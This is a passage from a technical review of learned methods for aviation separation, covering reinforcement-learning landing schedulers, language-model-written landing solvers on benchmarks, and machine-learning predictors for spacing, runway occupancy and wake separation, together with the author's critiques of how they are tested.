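The harder problem is that a mask checks only one step at a time. Suppose a Heavy and a Medium can both land now, and the Medium must land within 120 seconds. Landing either one first is legal at that moment. If the Heavy goes first, the Medium has to wait 157 seconds and misses its deadline, so no legal action remains. If the Medium goes first, the Heavy can follow 60 seconds later and both land legally. To rule out the first choice, the mask has to check that every other aircraft can still land in time after each possible landing. With many aircraft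 and tight time windows, this check amounts to solving the scheduling problem itself.

A scheduler can enforce some rules with a mask and encourage others through the reward. In the Zurich program, a mask prevented a release until the previous departure was clear of the runway, while wake spacing between departures was left to the reward. The 5-second shortfalls were in wake spacing.

### Repairing the output: a scheduler for Paris-Orly

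*A Graph-Enhanced Deep-Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Aircraft Landing Problem* (Maru, 2025) combines a reward for separation with a repair step. The data come from Paris-Orly airport and cover four periods between 07:00 and 23:00.

The scheduler represents the traffic as a graph in which each aircraft is a node linked to every other aircraft. Each node carries the aircraft's scheduled time, wake category, time window and priority score. A graph neural network updates each node's numbers twice using those of the other nodes, so the description of a Medium aircraft can reflect the Heavy due just ahead of it. The actor then produces a landing time for the aircraft. A formula keeps this time within the aircraft's time window, but nothing similar enforces separation at this stage.

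The reward has four weighted parts: 2.0 for keeping the required separation, 1.0 for avoiding delay, 0.5 for high throughput and 0.3 for even spacing. The larger weight on separation doesn't guarantee that it outweighs delay, because the balance also depends on how large each part is before weighting. In the example above, a weight of 1 outweighed a weight of 2 per second as soon as three aircraft were waiting.

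The network therefore doesn't have the last word. Conventional code takes the aircraft in order of priority, which favours Heavies, flights with narrow time windows and flights whose delay is costly. For each one it does the following:

1. Compare the proposed landing time with that of every aircraft already on the schedule.
2. Accept the time if each gap is at least the minimum plus a buffer, which Maru typically sets to 30 seconds.
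3. Otherwise move the time within the aircraft's window and compare again, up to seven attempts.
4. If all seven fail, go back to the last schedule that obeyed the rules.

If two Mediums already have landing times 180 seconds apart, a third cannot land between them because it would need 99 seconds on each side, or 198 in total. The code then has to look for an earlier or later time, and seven attempts may not be enough in heavy traffic. Although every airborne aircraft must land, Maru doesn't explain how an aircraft gets a landing time after using up its attempts.

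Repair also affects what the network learns. During training, the program computes the reward from the repaired time but stores it with the network's original proposal, so a proposal that breaks the separation minimum can earn a good reward because the code fixed it. This is reasonable if the network and the repair code will always run together, but it makes the network less likely to learn legal spacing itself.

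Training took about 40 hours, with 10,000 episodes for each scenario of 5, 10, 20 and 30 aircraft. Maru reports these averages on the Orly data.

| Method | Landings per hour | Average cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver (CPLEX) | 49 | 1,416 | over 3,600 s |
| Learned scheduler with repair | 47 | 1,478 | 1.8 s |
| Tabu search | 43 | 1,593 | 40.7 s |
| First come, first served | 34 | 1,770 | 0.1 s or less |

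Tabu search improves a schedule step by step and keeps a list of recent changes that it is not allowed to undo. The learned scheduler beat tabu search on all seven instances that Maru lists separately and came within three landings an hour of CPLEX on each.

The throughput figures are hard to reconcile with the separation table in the same paper, though. Two Medium aircraft must be 69 seconds apart, and no long sequence of landings can average less than that, so one runway can take at most 53 landings in an hour. On two afternoon instances the learned scheduler reached 58 and 57, and CPLEX reached 60. With the 30-second buffer the maximum drops to 37, but all seven results for the learned scheduler are at least 38.

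The throughput measure is also unclear. Maru defines it as the largest number of landings in any one hour, yet reports 45 and 58 for instances of only 30 aircraft. Those figures must be rates scaled up to an hour. Scaling raises the ceiling to about 54, still below the reported 58. Perhaps the runs used more than one runway, other minima, or no buffer. The ranking of the methods may still hold if they all ran under the same conditions, but we can't tell from the figures whether the schedules kept the minima.

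Maru does not report how many separation violations occurred in the network's proposals or the final schedules, or how often the seven attempts ran out, so it is unclear how much the repair code contributed. If the code moved one landing in a hundred, the network had learned the spacing rules, but if it moved most of them, the code produced the safe schedule and possibly much of the throughput too. A simple test would be to run the same repair code on each flight's scheduled time, without any network, and compare the results.

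### A slow solver as the opponent

Maru's main result is a 99.95 percent cut in computing time, from more than an hour with CPLEX to 1.8 seconds. But CPLEX is a slow way to solve this problem. Balakrishnan and Chandran's dynamic programming, which Maru cites, and Lin and Yang's algorithm both take only seconds for 50 aircraft.

Neither method was built for Maru's cost function, in which the cost per second of delay changes after 5, 15 and 30 minutes. But Balakrishnan and Chandran's method has a version with a separate cost for each flight, so the comparison is feasible. In that comparison, the learned scheduler would probably lose its speed advantage, and its schedules would be slightly worse. Its longest runs, on files covering four hours of traffic, took 4 to 6 seconds, but no controller needs to fix the landing order four hours ahead.

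The Orly instances also favour exact methods because their arrival times are fixed and known. The case for a learned scheduler is strongest when arrival times are uncertain.

### Direct routes into Tianjin

Jiang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct-to Initial Approach Fix*, studied a narrower decision and included some uncertainty. Flights entering the airspace around Tianjin, in northern China, have an indirect published route. Controllers usually shorten it by telling the pilot to fly straight to the initial approach fix, the point where the approach begins. The timing of that instruction determines when the flight joins the landing queue and whether it passes too close to traffic bound for Beijing Daxing airport.

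The program controls one flight per episode. Every second it either leaves the flight on the published route or sends it direct, and sending it direct ends the episode. The scenario also contains five arrivals from other directions and one crossing flight.

The state is three numbers, one each for the aircraft ahead in the queue, the aircraft behind and the crossing flight. For each of these aircraft, the simulator checks whether separation from it would hold if the pilot turned after 1 second, 2 seconds, and so on up to 10. The number is 1 if separation holds for all ten delays, −1 if it holds for none, and in between otherwise.

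The program gets 1 point if every separation holds after the turn and loses 1 if any fails. It also loses 0.001 points for each second before the decision. The longest possible wait, 436 seconds, loses 0.44 points, while having a conflict instead of a clean turn lowers the reward by 2, so the program can never gain by accepting a certain conflict. It can still gain by accepting a small risk of one, because turning 100 seconds earlier saves 0.1 points, which offsets an extra 5 percent chance of a conflict. The discount factor of 0.999 per second roughly doubles the risk that an earlier turn can offset.

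Jiang and colleagues tested the trained program on 10,000 random scenarios. It had no conflicts, and flights took an average of 451 seconds to cross the area. A comparison rule, which sent the flight direct as soon as the predicted path was clear, had 70 conflicts and an average of 449 seconds. The team also found that training first without random pilot delays, and then adding them, cut the training time on an ordinary laptop from 3.4 hours to about 0.6 hours, with the same results.

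Zero conflicts in 10,000 independent trials gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the conflict rate. That rate would still allow about 74 losses of separation a year on a runway with 248,000 annual landings. A simulator can run far more than 10,000 scenarios, so a much lower bound would have been easy to get.

The program had little to learn, because the three state numbers already cover pilot delays of up to 10 seconds and the delay in the simulator never exceeds 5. A fixed rule that waited until all three numbers were 1 would avoid nearly every conflict that waiting can avoid. The comparison rule had no margin for delay, even though controllers normally add one, according to the paper. A rule with a 5-second margin would have made the comparison fairer.

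The simulator's separation rules are also looser than ICAO's. It requires 5 miles when a Medium follows a Heavy and 3 miles for any other pair, but ICAO's table requires 4 miles between two Heavies. If half the aircraft are Heavies in random order, a quarter of the neighbouring pairs in the queue are two Heavies. The simulator would count many of these pairs as conflict-free at only 3 miles.

Converting miles to seconds causes another problem. Jiang and colleagues assume a speed of 180 knots, so 5 miles become 100 seconds. If both aircraft then slow down in the same way, they land 100 seconds apart, but at 140 knots that is only 3.9 miles. The final approach controller would have to widen the gap again.

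The simulator has no wind, aircraft turn instantly and slow down at a constant rate, and the program handles arrivals from only one direction. Jiang and colleagues describe the work as an early step. They plan to coordinate flights from several directions and to add speed control and more kinds of uncertainty.

### Learned separation since 2025

Newer work on learned separation deals mostly with drones and air taxis, which have no long record of human control to compare against. It is still relevant because the problem of merging several streams of aircraft into one is the same.

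Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one program to adjust the speed and heading of ten drones at a time as they merged towards a landing point. The drones came too close less often than on autopilot alone, and they finished faster than under Modified Voltage Potential, a rule-based method in which each drone steers itself away from conflicts. The rule-based method was safer, however, because the learned program did badly in a set of outlier scenarios. This is a serious problem for landings, since a scheduler can have an excellent average and still do badly in an unusual arrangement of traffic.

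Learned controllers can also overfit to the airspace they trained in. In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei (2026) tried to fix this by describing the surrounding traffic in relative terms and training across many traffic patterns and crossing angles. The network gave each aircraft speed advice. Of the versions with one, two and three layers, the one-layer network performed best, with near-zero rates of near mid-air collision. Some losses of separation remained, but they were shorter than with the larger networks.

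Maru argues that the Orly landing scheduler adapts to other runway layouts and aircraft classifications without retraining, but the reported tests vary only the time of day and the number of aircraft. They all use one separation table and traffic from one airport.

### Landing solvers written by language models

A language model can also write the scheduling program instead of scheduling landings itself. The airport would then run ordinary code, which engineers can read and test line by line, and would not use the model during operations.

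*CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark behind most of these tests. Its 36 optimisation problems include aircraft landing, with instances from Beasley's public library. A model gets a description of the problem and some practice instances, and writes a solver. The solver has 10 seconds on one processor for each hidden test instance. A schedule scores 1 if it matches the best known cost, 0.5 if it has twice that cost, and 0 if it breaks a separation minimum or a time window. The solver also scores 0 on an instance if it crashes or runs out of time.

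Across all 36 problems, the 2025 models had more trouble satisfying the constraints than finding high-quality solutions. The best system, in which OpenAI's o3-mini improved its own solver over 64 rounds, produced valid answers on every instance for 56 percent of the problems. The researchers, with half an hour per problem and any tools they liked, reached 61 percent.

*Memory-Guided Tree Search with Cross-Branch Knowledge Transfer for LLM Solver Synthesis* reports separate figures for aircraft landing using newer models. In its own method, the model tries several designs in turn and keeps notes on what failed.

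| Who wrote the solver | Score | Valid schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, one attempt | 0.0002 | 14% |
| GPT-5 Chat, one attempt | 0.03 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B, one attempt | 0.17 | 93% |
| Human experts, published solver | 0.60 | not given |
| GPT-5-mini, one attempt | 0.62 | 93% |
| o3-mini, one attempt | 0.81 | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini with the note-keeping search | 0.88 | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini with FunSearch, an evolutionary search | 0.88 | 97% |

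The DeepSeek model's solver, in the middle of the table, obeyed the rules almost as often as the best solvers, but its schedules were poor. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 29 instances, with the best solvers failing on one. Those solvers averaged about 0.91 on the other 28, which corresponds to costs roughly 10 percent above the best known.

A schedule that breaks a separation minimum scores zero, but when scores are averaged, a solver can make up for that zero on other instances. Suppose one solver gives valid schedules on all 29 instances and scores 0.85 on each, while another scores 0.89 on 28 instances and breaks a minimum on the last. The second solver averages 0.859 and ranks higher. The note-keeping search guards against this by choosing among solvers that were valid on every practice instance, if it has found any. The solver it chose still failed on a hidden test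 instance.

Human design choices matter a good deal in these experiments. *Beyond Algorithm Evolution* used GPT-4o-mini, already an old model by then, and treated any schedule with a violation as worthless. On the 11 single-runway instances, three well-known search frameworks averaged between 43 and 56 percent of the reference quality, while the new framework averaged 106 percent.

But its starting point was an algorithm that people had designed, including the split between ordering and timing. Because a linear program sets the times, the search only has to choose the order. On one instance the starting algorithm scored 88 percent before the language model had changed anything, while the best rival framework reached 49. The model then raised the score to 100. On another instance the starting algorithm scored 108 percent, already better than the reference. Scores above 100 percent also show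 that some of the reference schedules are not optimal. In one case the new schedule's cost was 30 percent lower.

Many failures are programming errors. *Large Language Model for Discrete Optimization Problems* (2026) classified the errors in landing code from GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models, and found that programs often stopped because of an invalid value, with no clear advantage for the stronger models. Crashes are easy to notice, but a solver that puts a Light aircraft too close behind a Heavy one still finishes and prints a normal-looking schedule, so the error shows up only if every pair is checked separately.

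All these models date from 2025 or before. *SpecEvo* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) used GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 for occasional redesigns and a small, cheap model for routine changes. Its combined score over the 36 problems was 3.8 percent above the strongest competitor's. The models on sale at the end of 2026 are much better at programming than any of these, so the published landing scores probably understate what a language model can now do. Top scores on this benchmark are already near 0.9, so its instances may soon stop being a useful test.

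### What the tests leave out

The Orly tests and the library instances express separation as a fixed number of seconds. The 157 seconds for a Medium behind a Heavy is correct only in still air. In a 30-knot headwind, keeping the Medium 5 miles behind takes 210 seconds. A scheduler that still used 157 seconds would have the Medium only 3.5 miles behind when the Heavy began its last 5 miles. An engineer can quickly put a new table into Maru's repair code, but the network would keep proposing times that suit the old table, and the code would have to adjust many more of them.

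The tables also differ from one study to the next. These are the minima in seconds for the same pairs of aircraft.

| Pair | Balakrishnan and Chandran | Maru | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy behind Heavy | 96 | 96 | 60 |
| Medium behind Heavy | 157 | 157 | 100 |
| Medium behind Medium | 69 | 69 | 60 |
| Light behind Heavy | 196 | 240 | no Lights |
| Light behind Medium | 131 | 156 | no Lights |

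A schedule that places a Light 200 seconds behind a Heavy meets the separation minimum in one column but violates it in the next. Throughput figures from different papers are therefore not comparable, and a claim that a scheduler "maintained separation" should be reported with the separation table used.

Pilots respond almost perfectly in most simulators. In the Tianjin study they turn within 5 seconds of the instruction, during which an aircraft at 280 knots flies 0.4 miles. The Zurich simulator allows delays of up to 20 seconds before a take-off. A 20-second delay at Tianjin would add 1.6 miles, and the program's three numbers cover only the next 10 seconds. Pilots also mishear instructions, ask for a different speed or decline a turn because of a storm cell, and the Tianjin program can only wait when they do.

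Aircraft types that are rare in real traffic are also rare in test data. *A Dantzig-Wolfe Reformulation for Automated Aircraft Arrival Routing and Scheduling* (2025) relabels 13 aircraft as Light to test its method, because its real arrivals included only Mediums and Heavies. The Zurich team drew Heavies, Mediums and Lights with equal probability, which gives a program more practice with unusual pairs than real traffic would. Maru's network has codes for only three categories, so an A380 cannot appear in its state.

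The schedulers do not model emergencies. The Tianjin state has no way to mark an aircraft in distress. At Orly, a controller could try to represent an emergency as a very high delay cost, but the priority score also includes other factors, one of which gives Heavies the most credit and Lights none, so a Light with an engine failure might not come first. The cost would also be far outside the range the network was trained on.

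Neither study includes go-arounds, which are much more common than emergencies. In both, every aircraft with a landing time lands on its first approach. In practice, some go around and return a few minutes later with less fuel and a shorter time window, and the scheduler has to fit them in among aircraft that already have landing times.

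## Learned spacing predictions tested on recorded flights

A learned predictor only supplies an estimate to a fixed spacing rule, so researchers can check that estimate against recorded flights. They can't do this with the schedulers in the previous section.

### What controllers achieve without a prediction

A prediction has to improve on what controllers already do from experience. Van Baren, Chalon-Morgan and Treve (2015) measured that practice in *The current practice of separation delivery at major European airports*, using about 50,000 landings of Heavies and Mediums at five airports. All the landings came from busy periods, with at least three aircraft on the last 10 miles of the approach. The buffer (the actual gap minus the separation minimum) averaged 1.7 miles at 10 miles from the threshold, 1.1 miles at 4 miles, and 0.5 miles just before the runway.

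The standard deviation of that last figure was also about 0.5 miles. If the buffers follow a bell curve, about one gap in six ended below the minimum. Many of those gaps may have been legal visual approaches. Some control units also file a report only when a gap is more than half a mile short. The radar tracks do not show which explanation fits which pair, so they cannot reliably show how often controllers space aircraft too closely by mistake.

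Part of the spread comes from the final speed, which can vary by 20 knots either way within one aircraft type, depending on weight and weather. An aircraft needs 90 seconds for the last 4 miles at 160 knots and 120 seconds at 120 knots. The buffers and the compression barely changed with the headwind at the runway.

### Predicting flying time on the last miles

Herrema, Treve and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of feasible machine learning techniques for predicting the time to fly*, compared ten trained methods with an existing EUROCONTROL analytical model. The inputs included aircraft type, runway, wind, visibility and the aircraft's speed 10 miles out. One of the best methods was the Lasso, a linear formula that drops inputs of little use. The table gives its root mean square error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight, on flights not used in training.

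| Flights | Stretch (miles from threshold) | Analytical model | Trained, with wind | Trained, without wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-800, first airport | 8.5 to 0.5 | 6.4 s | 5.0 s | 8.0 s |
| Boeing 737-800, first airport | 4.5 to 0.5 | 3.7 s | 2.9 s | 4.6 s |
| Airbus A320, second airport | 8.5 to 0.5 | 4.8 s | 4.8 s | 7.3 s |
| Airbus A320, second airport | 4.5 to 0.5 | 3.7 s | 3.8 s | 4.9 s |

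With wind data, learning cut the error by about a fifth at the first airport but did not reduce it at the second. A working tool would also have worse wind data. Herrema and colleagues calculated the headwind on each half-mile of the approach from the flight's own ground speed and airspeed there, which aren't known until the aircraft has flown that half-mile. A live tool would have to use a forecast or the wind that earlier aircraft met, so its error would probably fall between those in the last two columns. The researchers also point out that the most useful input, ground speed at 10 miles, comes too late because the controller needs the spacing before then.

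The data cleaning matters even more for safety. Before splitting the flights into training and test sets, the team removed those whose time or speed on any half-mile was more than two standard deviations from the average. This is a common way to remove faulty records, but on a bell curve, a buffer that allows 2 percent of gaps to be too small ends 2.05 standard deviations from the average, so the cleaning removes almost exactly the flights needed to test it.

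In *Probabilistic Prediction of Separation Buffer to Compensate for the Closing Effect* (2021), Förster, Schultz and Fricke later predicted how long an aircraft takes to fly from the turn onto final approach to the runway threshold. They used the prediction to advise controllers how many seconds the aircraft should lose or gain. The mean absolute error was 4.3 seconds, or 2.2 percent, which implies an average flying time of a little over three minutes. The root mean square error was 6.3 seconds.

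Together, those two error figures show that most predictions were better than a bell curve would suggest and a few were much worse. A bell curve with a root mean square error of 6.3 seconds would have a mean absolute error of 5.0 seconds, but the actual figure was 4.3. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, comes closer to this ratio. With the same root mean square error, a buffer that covers all but 1 flight in 1,000 would need to be 19 seconds under the bell curve and 28 under the Laplace distribution, so an engineer can't choose the buffer from the average error alone.

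Förster, Schultz and Fricke used a quantile regression forest, which assumes neither shape. Each of its many decision trees sorts past flights into groups with similar inputs. To predict a new flight's flying time, the forest uses the spread of flying times in the matching groups. Its predictions can never fall outside the range of times in the training data, so if the fastest A320 in that data took 170 seconds, the forest assigns zero probability to 165 seconds.

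### Predicting runway occupancy

Runway occupancy matters most for pairs with no wake minimum, such as a Medium aircraft behind another Medium, which made up 80 to 90 percent of the pairs that van Baren and colleagues studied.

EUROCONTROL's *ROCAT Solution* (2023) shows how to turn occupancy times into distances. ICAO's 2.5-mile radar limit, like the FAA's, requires an average occupancy of at most 50 seconds, and an aircraft covers that distance in 50 seconds at 180 knots. EUROCONTROL applies the same speed to each aircraft type on each runway:

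spacing in miles = average occupancy in seconds × 180 / 3600

The formula sets a spacing of 2.6 miles behind an aircraft type that averages 52 seconds on the runway. A follower would have to fly at 180 knots to cover that distance in 52 seconds. No aircraft flies the last miles to the runway that fast, so the formula has a hidden buffer. At 140 knots, the follower takes 67 seconds to fly 2.6 miles, 15 seconds longer than the leader's average time on the runway.

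A trained model can replace the average. It may use the airline, departure airport, hour, wind, rain or fog, but only information available to the tool 5 to 10 minutes before landing, which excludes touchdown speed. Engineers then lower the 180 knots step by step until the share of pairs with too small a gap equals the share under the simple method, which is 2 percent in EUROCONTROL's example. If 170 knots gives the same 2 percent, the spacing behind the 52-second type drops to 2.46 miles, which saves just under 4 seconds.

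All of the improvement in accuracy is used to increase capacity, and the overall risk stays the same. The risk could still rise for a few aircraft types and fall for the rest, because the comparison covers only the total.

To get enough pairs, EUROCONTROL treats every flight as the possible leader of any other flight that landed within 5 minutes of it. This adds examples of rare combinations, but the follower in such a pair never reacted to that leader. EUROCONTROL also notes that the 2 percent overstates how often the runway would still be occupied, because the calculation places every aircraft exactly at its minimum and controllers usually leave more. This becomes less reassuring as separation delivery tools improve, because they are meant to help controllers leave less.

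### Aiming a buffer at an error rate

In 2022 De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, in *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*, set out a general design for such tools. It begins with two models. One predicts the quantity itself, such as the leader's time on the runway, and the other predicts how much to add. If *f* is the prediction, *b* the buffer and *y* the time that the leader actually takes, then

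error rate = probability that *f* + *b* < *y*

The air traffic company chooses an acceptable error rate, and the regulator has to agree. De Petris and colleagues suggest basing it on how often gaps at the airport fall short today. That rate could easily be too high because the records include visual approaches.

If the accepted rate is 2 percent, the buffer model estimates the 0.98 quantile of the prediction error, the value that 98 percent of errors do not exceed. Engineers can train a model to do this with a penalty of 0.98 for each second the buffer is too small and 0.02 for each second it is too large. The total penalty is then lowest when 49 errors lie below the buffer for every one above it.

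Suppose a model predicts that an aircraft will spend 52 seconds on the runway, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 seconds on a dry runway and 9 on a wet one. The 0.98 quantile lies 2.05 standard deviations above the average, so the buffer is 10.3 seconds when dry and 18.5 when wet. The follower must therefore arrive at least 62 seconds after the leader on a dry runway and 71 on a wet one, which at 140 knots is 2.4 and 2.7 miles. The 2.5-mile radar limit would therefore set the gap on the dry runway. A real tool would also need a margin for uncertainty in the follower's speed, which this example treats as known.

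If the airport used one buffer for all landings and the runway was wet for a fifth of them, a buffer of 12.8 seconds would give the intended overall error rate of 2 percent. But the rate would be 0.5 percent on the dry runway and almost 8 percent on the wet one. The two buffers for dry and wet runways keep both rates at 2 percent and are also shorter on average, at 11.9 seconds. De Petris and colleagues call an error rate homogeneous if it stays the same across conditions, and they include this property in their definition of a safety-critical application.

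One model could produce both the prediction and the buffer, but they prefer separate models so that an engineer can see whether a large spacing comes from the expected value or from its uncertainty.

### Where the tool may trust the models

A buffer model can also be wrong, especially about aircraft that are rare in its training data. So the framework adds tests called coverage functions. Each one measures the error rate on a subset of flights that neither model was trained on, such as all landings by one aircraft type. The subset counts as covered if its error rate meets the target.

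For pairs outside the covered subsets, a fallback designed only to be safe sets the spacing. It can be a physical rule, a simple statistic or the controller's own judgement. A short decision tree, called the strategy selector, chooses between the models and the fallback for each pair. Engineers then test the whole chain on a fourth data set that no earlier step has used. With less data, the predictor and the buffer model can share a set, but the buffers may then be too small because a model's errors are smaller on its own training flights than on new ones.

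The tests need many flights. If an aircraft type lands 150 times without an error, its true error rate is below 2 percent with 95 percent confidence. With 1,000 landings, the same conclusion holds for up to 12 errors. A buffer aimed at exactly 2 percent would produce about 20, and the true rate could then be as high as 2.9 percent. A test that requires this upper bound to be below 2 percent would therefore reject many buffers that work as designed. De Petris and colleagues describe a looser test for their landing tool, which requires only that the statistical bounds be close enough to the target, but they don't say how close.

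Herrema and colleagues found that a flying-time model stabilized after about 60 flights for each aircraft type and wind band. Sixty flights may be enough to estimate an average, but the 0.98 quantile of 60 errors depends almost entirely on the worst one or two. A type that lands twice a week would need almost a year and a half to reach 150 flights, and much longer to reach 150 in strong wind.

Testing one feature at a time can miss errors that occur when features combine. Suppose that of 10,000 landings, 500 involve a certain turboprop, 500 take place in strong wind, and 25 are the turboprop in strong wind. If the error rate is 20 percent for those 25 landings and 0.8 percent for all others, it is about 1.8 percent for the turboprop overall and for strong wind overall, and both pass. A selector that checks each feature separately would therefore use the model for the turboprop in strong wind,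 where one gap in five is too small.

De Petris and colleagues acknowledge that their selector assumes the features are independent and that this is usually unrealistic. In their example, an airline fails the test because of one poorly predicted aircraft type, so the tool needlessly rejects predictions for its well-predicted type and capacity is lost. The same assumption could also be unsafe, because an airline could pass the test on the strength of its well-predicted type, and the tool would then accept predictions for the other. Testing combinations of airline and aircraft type would catch this, but each combination has fewer flights, so more pairs would go to the fallback.

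### COAST and the departure timer

The framework has been tested most thoroughly in COAST (Calibration of Optimised Arrival Spacing Tool), a EUROCONTROL prototype that trains models on an airport's past traffic and weather for use in a separation delivery tool. The delivery tool shows the controller two marks behind each leader. The final target distance is where the follower should be when the leader crosses the threshold, and the initial target distance lies further back to allow for compression.

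COAST predicts flying time with a separate linear formula for each distance from the runway. The buffer model uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. To train it, COAST calculates the gap each recorded pair would have had if the controller had put the follower exactly on the mark, and compares it with the minimum.

The selector accepts a flight if its airline and aircraft type are both covered. It accepts a pair if both flights, the runway, and the combination of leader category, follower category and wind are covered. It does not separately check individual aircraft types in particular winds, so the turboprop problem can still occur. When the selector rejects a flight or pair, COAST uses average airspeeds for the type in that wind band, or the worst behaviour in the wake category if the type is too rare for an average.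 It then adds a buffer based on the high end of past errors.

Engineers can't use recorded flights for the second stage of validation, so they invent inputs, including rare aircraft in extreme winds, and compare COAST's spacing with that of a simple analytical model based on aircraft type and wind. COAST should give smaller buffers for common cases and larger ones for rare cases. They also change the training data slightly to see whether its spacing stays much the same.

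EUROCONTROL expects COAST and its display to raise landings at peak times by up to 5 percent in light wind, and more in strong wind. De Petris and colleagues describe COAST's design but publish no measured error rate for it, so readers cannot check how well it performs.

The same gap exists for a second application, a countdown timer that shows tower controllers when the next aircraft may take off. An earlier version used analytical models. *Machine Learning Supporting Enhanced Optimized Spacing Delivery between Consecutive Departing Aircraft* describes a learned version, which predicts take-off roll time, take-off roll distance, climb and airspeed. One buffer model covers the combined errors of all four predictions and the wind. As of 2022, the team had tested the learned version only on recorded local departures, without the invented cases.

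Neither the framework paper nor EUROCONTROL's 2023 guidance names an airport where controllers space aircraft with these learned models.

### Learned wake separations at Paris

The third application has published results. In *Dynamic Pairwise Wake Vortex Separations for Arrivals Using Predictive Machine Learning Models*, Frigerio, De Visscher and colleagues tried to shorten wake minima at Paris-Charles de Gaulle whenever the wake would be gone sooner than the rules assume. They used lidar tracks, radar data and half-hourly weather reports for about 24,000 flights, training their models on flights from 2016 and testing them on flights from 2017.

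One group of models predicts how soon both vortices will have drifted out of a box around the follower's approach path. The box's half-width is half the follower's wingspan, plus half the distance between the vortices, plus 35 m for navigation error. For an A320 behind an A310, that comes to about 69 m. Separate models predict the time a wake takes to clear half-widths from 40 m to 140 m in 20 m steps, so for this pair the tool interpolates between the 60 m and 80 m predictions.

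Another group predicts how soon the wake will be weak enough for the following aircraft. At the predicted time, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of wake strength must be no higher than those a follower could meet at today's separation distance in the reasonable worst case.

The tool takes the shorter of the two predictions. If that is longer than the current minimum, the current minimum stays. More than half of the test flights could have landed closer together. The average reduction was 9 seconds, and it ranged from 3 seconds in a mild crosswind to 37 in a strong one. Some predicted gaps were only 20 to 40 seconds, which is shorter than the radar and runway limits allow.

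For the drift models, Frigerio and colleagues set the error target at 3 percent, because a vortex was inside the box for 3 percent of pairs at today's separation minima. The measured rate stayed below 3 percent in every crosswind band. They call the target conservative because today's rate is an average and is higher in light wind.

In stronger wind, comparison with the average rate allows shorter gaps, which can raise the average itself. Suppose half of all landings take place in light wind, where 5 percent of pairs have a vortex in the box, and half in stronger wind, where 1 percent do. The average is 3 percent. In light wind the tool keeps today's minima, so the rate there stays at 5 percent, but in stronger wind it may shorten gaps until the rate reaches 3 percent. The new average is 4 percent. Every step meets the criterion, yet the total number of pairs with a vortex in the box rises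 by a third. That might be acceptable, since a vortex in the box need not be strong or hit the follower, but a safety case would have to argue this openly.

Taking the shorter of two predictions adds a further risk, because the tool is more likely to pick a prediction that is too short. If two predictions are equally good and unbiased, the shorter one is too short by a little over half a standard deviation on average. Frigerio and colleagues checked the drift and decay models separately, and the combined prediction needs its own check.

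The training data also omit the most dangerous wakes. The 80 m model learns from the time a wake took to move 80 m aside, so it can't learn from wakes that never moved that far or that the lidar lost track of before they did. A separate classifier therefore estimates whether such a time would exist, and the tool falls back to the standard minimum if the classifier predicts that it wouldn't. The safety of the drift models depends heavily on that classifier, but the published results don't include its error rate.

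The airport's gain depends on its traffic. If 40 aircraft land in an hour and 15 percent of the pairs have a wake minimum, saving 9 seconds on each of those 6 pairs frees 54 seconds, which is less than one extra landing needs. Saving 37 seconds on each would free nearly four minutes, enough for two extra landings. Paris has more wide-body traffic than most airports, so a larger share of its pairs would have a wake minimum.

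An earlier German system had similar results. Holzäpfel's *Prediction of Dynamic Pairwise Wake Vortex Separations for Approach and Landing* reports that reduced separations would have been usable 75 percent of the time during tests at Frankfurt in the winter of 2006/07. Lidar confirmed the predicted times, but the simulated capacity gain was only 3 percent after accounting for the real traffic mix and other operating limits.

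The Paris tool works with information that is at least 15 minutes old when the aircraft lands. The most useful input for the drift models was the sideways speed of the previous measured wake, which had more than half of the total weight. An airport would need a lidar running all day, and the shorter gaps would come too late for an arrival manager that had already fixed the order.

### When the data change

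Training data go out of date as airlines change their fleets and speed procedures, airports build new runway exits, and the seasons change. Statisticians call the growing mismatch between old and new data "drift".

Förster and Fricke (2024), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Estimated Time of Arrival*, trained models on arrivals at Phoenix from 1 to 16 August 2022 to predict the remaining time to landing from anywhere in the terminal area. The best was a mixture density network, a neural network that combines several bell curves into one probability distribution. They tested it on the last full week of August and then on the first week of December.

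The test checks whether the model's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. If a model gives a 90 percent interval for each landing time, about 90 percent of aircraft should land within their intervals. In August the share was slightly too low at most confidence levels. In December it was far too low, because the model's errors had grown but its intervals were still suited to August. Förster and Fricke consider this unacceptable for a safety-critical use.

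Training on only two weeks of summer data is a severe test, and any serious tool would train on at least a year. The 954,056 training samples also come from only roughly 5,000 flights, because they are points along flight paths at 5-second intervals, and an aircraft that spends 15 minutes in the area supplies 180 of them.

Even a small shift in conditions can make a buffer too short. In the dry-runway example, the 10.3-second buffer gave a 2 percent error rate. If a closed exit keeps every aircraft on the runway 5 seconds longer and nobody retrains the model, the error rate rises to 15 percent. Neither the predictor nor the buffer model has an input that would indicate the closure.

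The framework catches some kinds of drift. It uses the fallback for a new aircraft type, which has no coverage, and for any combination of wake categories and wind that failed its test. But coverage functions use only listed features, and the closed exit isn't one of them. EUROCONTROL covers that case in its guidance on runway occupancy by asking airports to measure or recalculate the times after any significant change to the runway. De Petris and colleagues leave live monitoring and continued training outside the framework.

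A predictor would be fairly easy to monitor, because every landing gives the true flying time or runway occupancy time to compare with the prediction, even if the controller left a generous gap. If the error rate rises from 2 to 15 percent, the next 100 landings will contain about 15 errors instead of 2. For an aircraft type that lands once a day, the first error would take about a week to appear, and a convincing number would take months.

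A method called conformal prediction offers a more automatic correction. It sets the buffer directly from a list of recent errors, without assuming any shape for their distribution. For a 2 percent target it needs at least 49 past errors, since with fewer than that even the largest one isn't a safe enough bound. Its guarantee holds only if new flights resemble those on the list. An adaptive version updates the quantile it aims at after every case:

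new rate = old rate + *γ* × (0.02 − miss)

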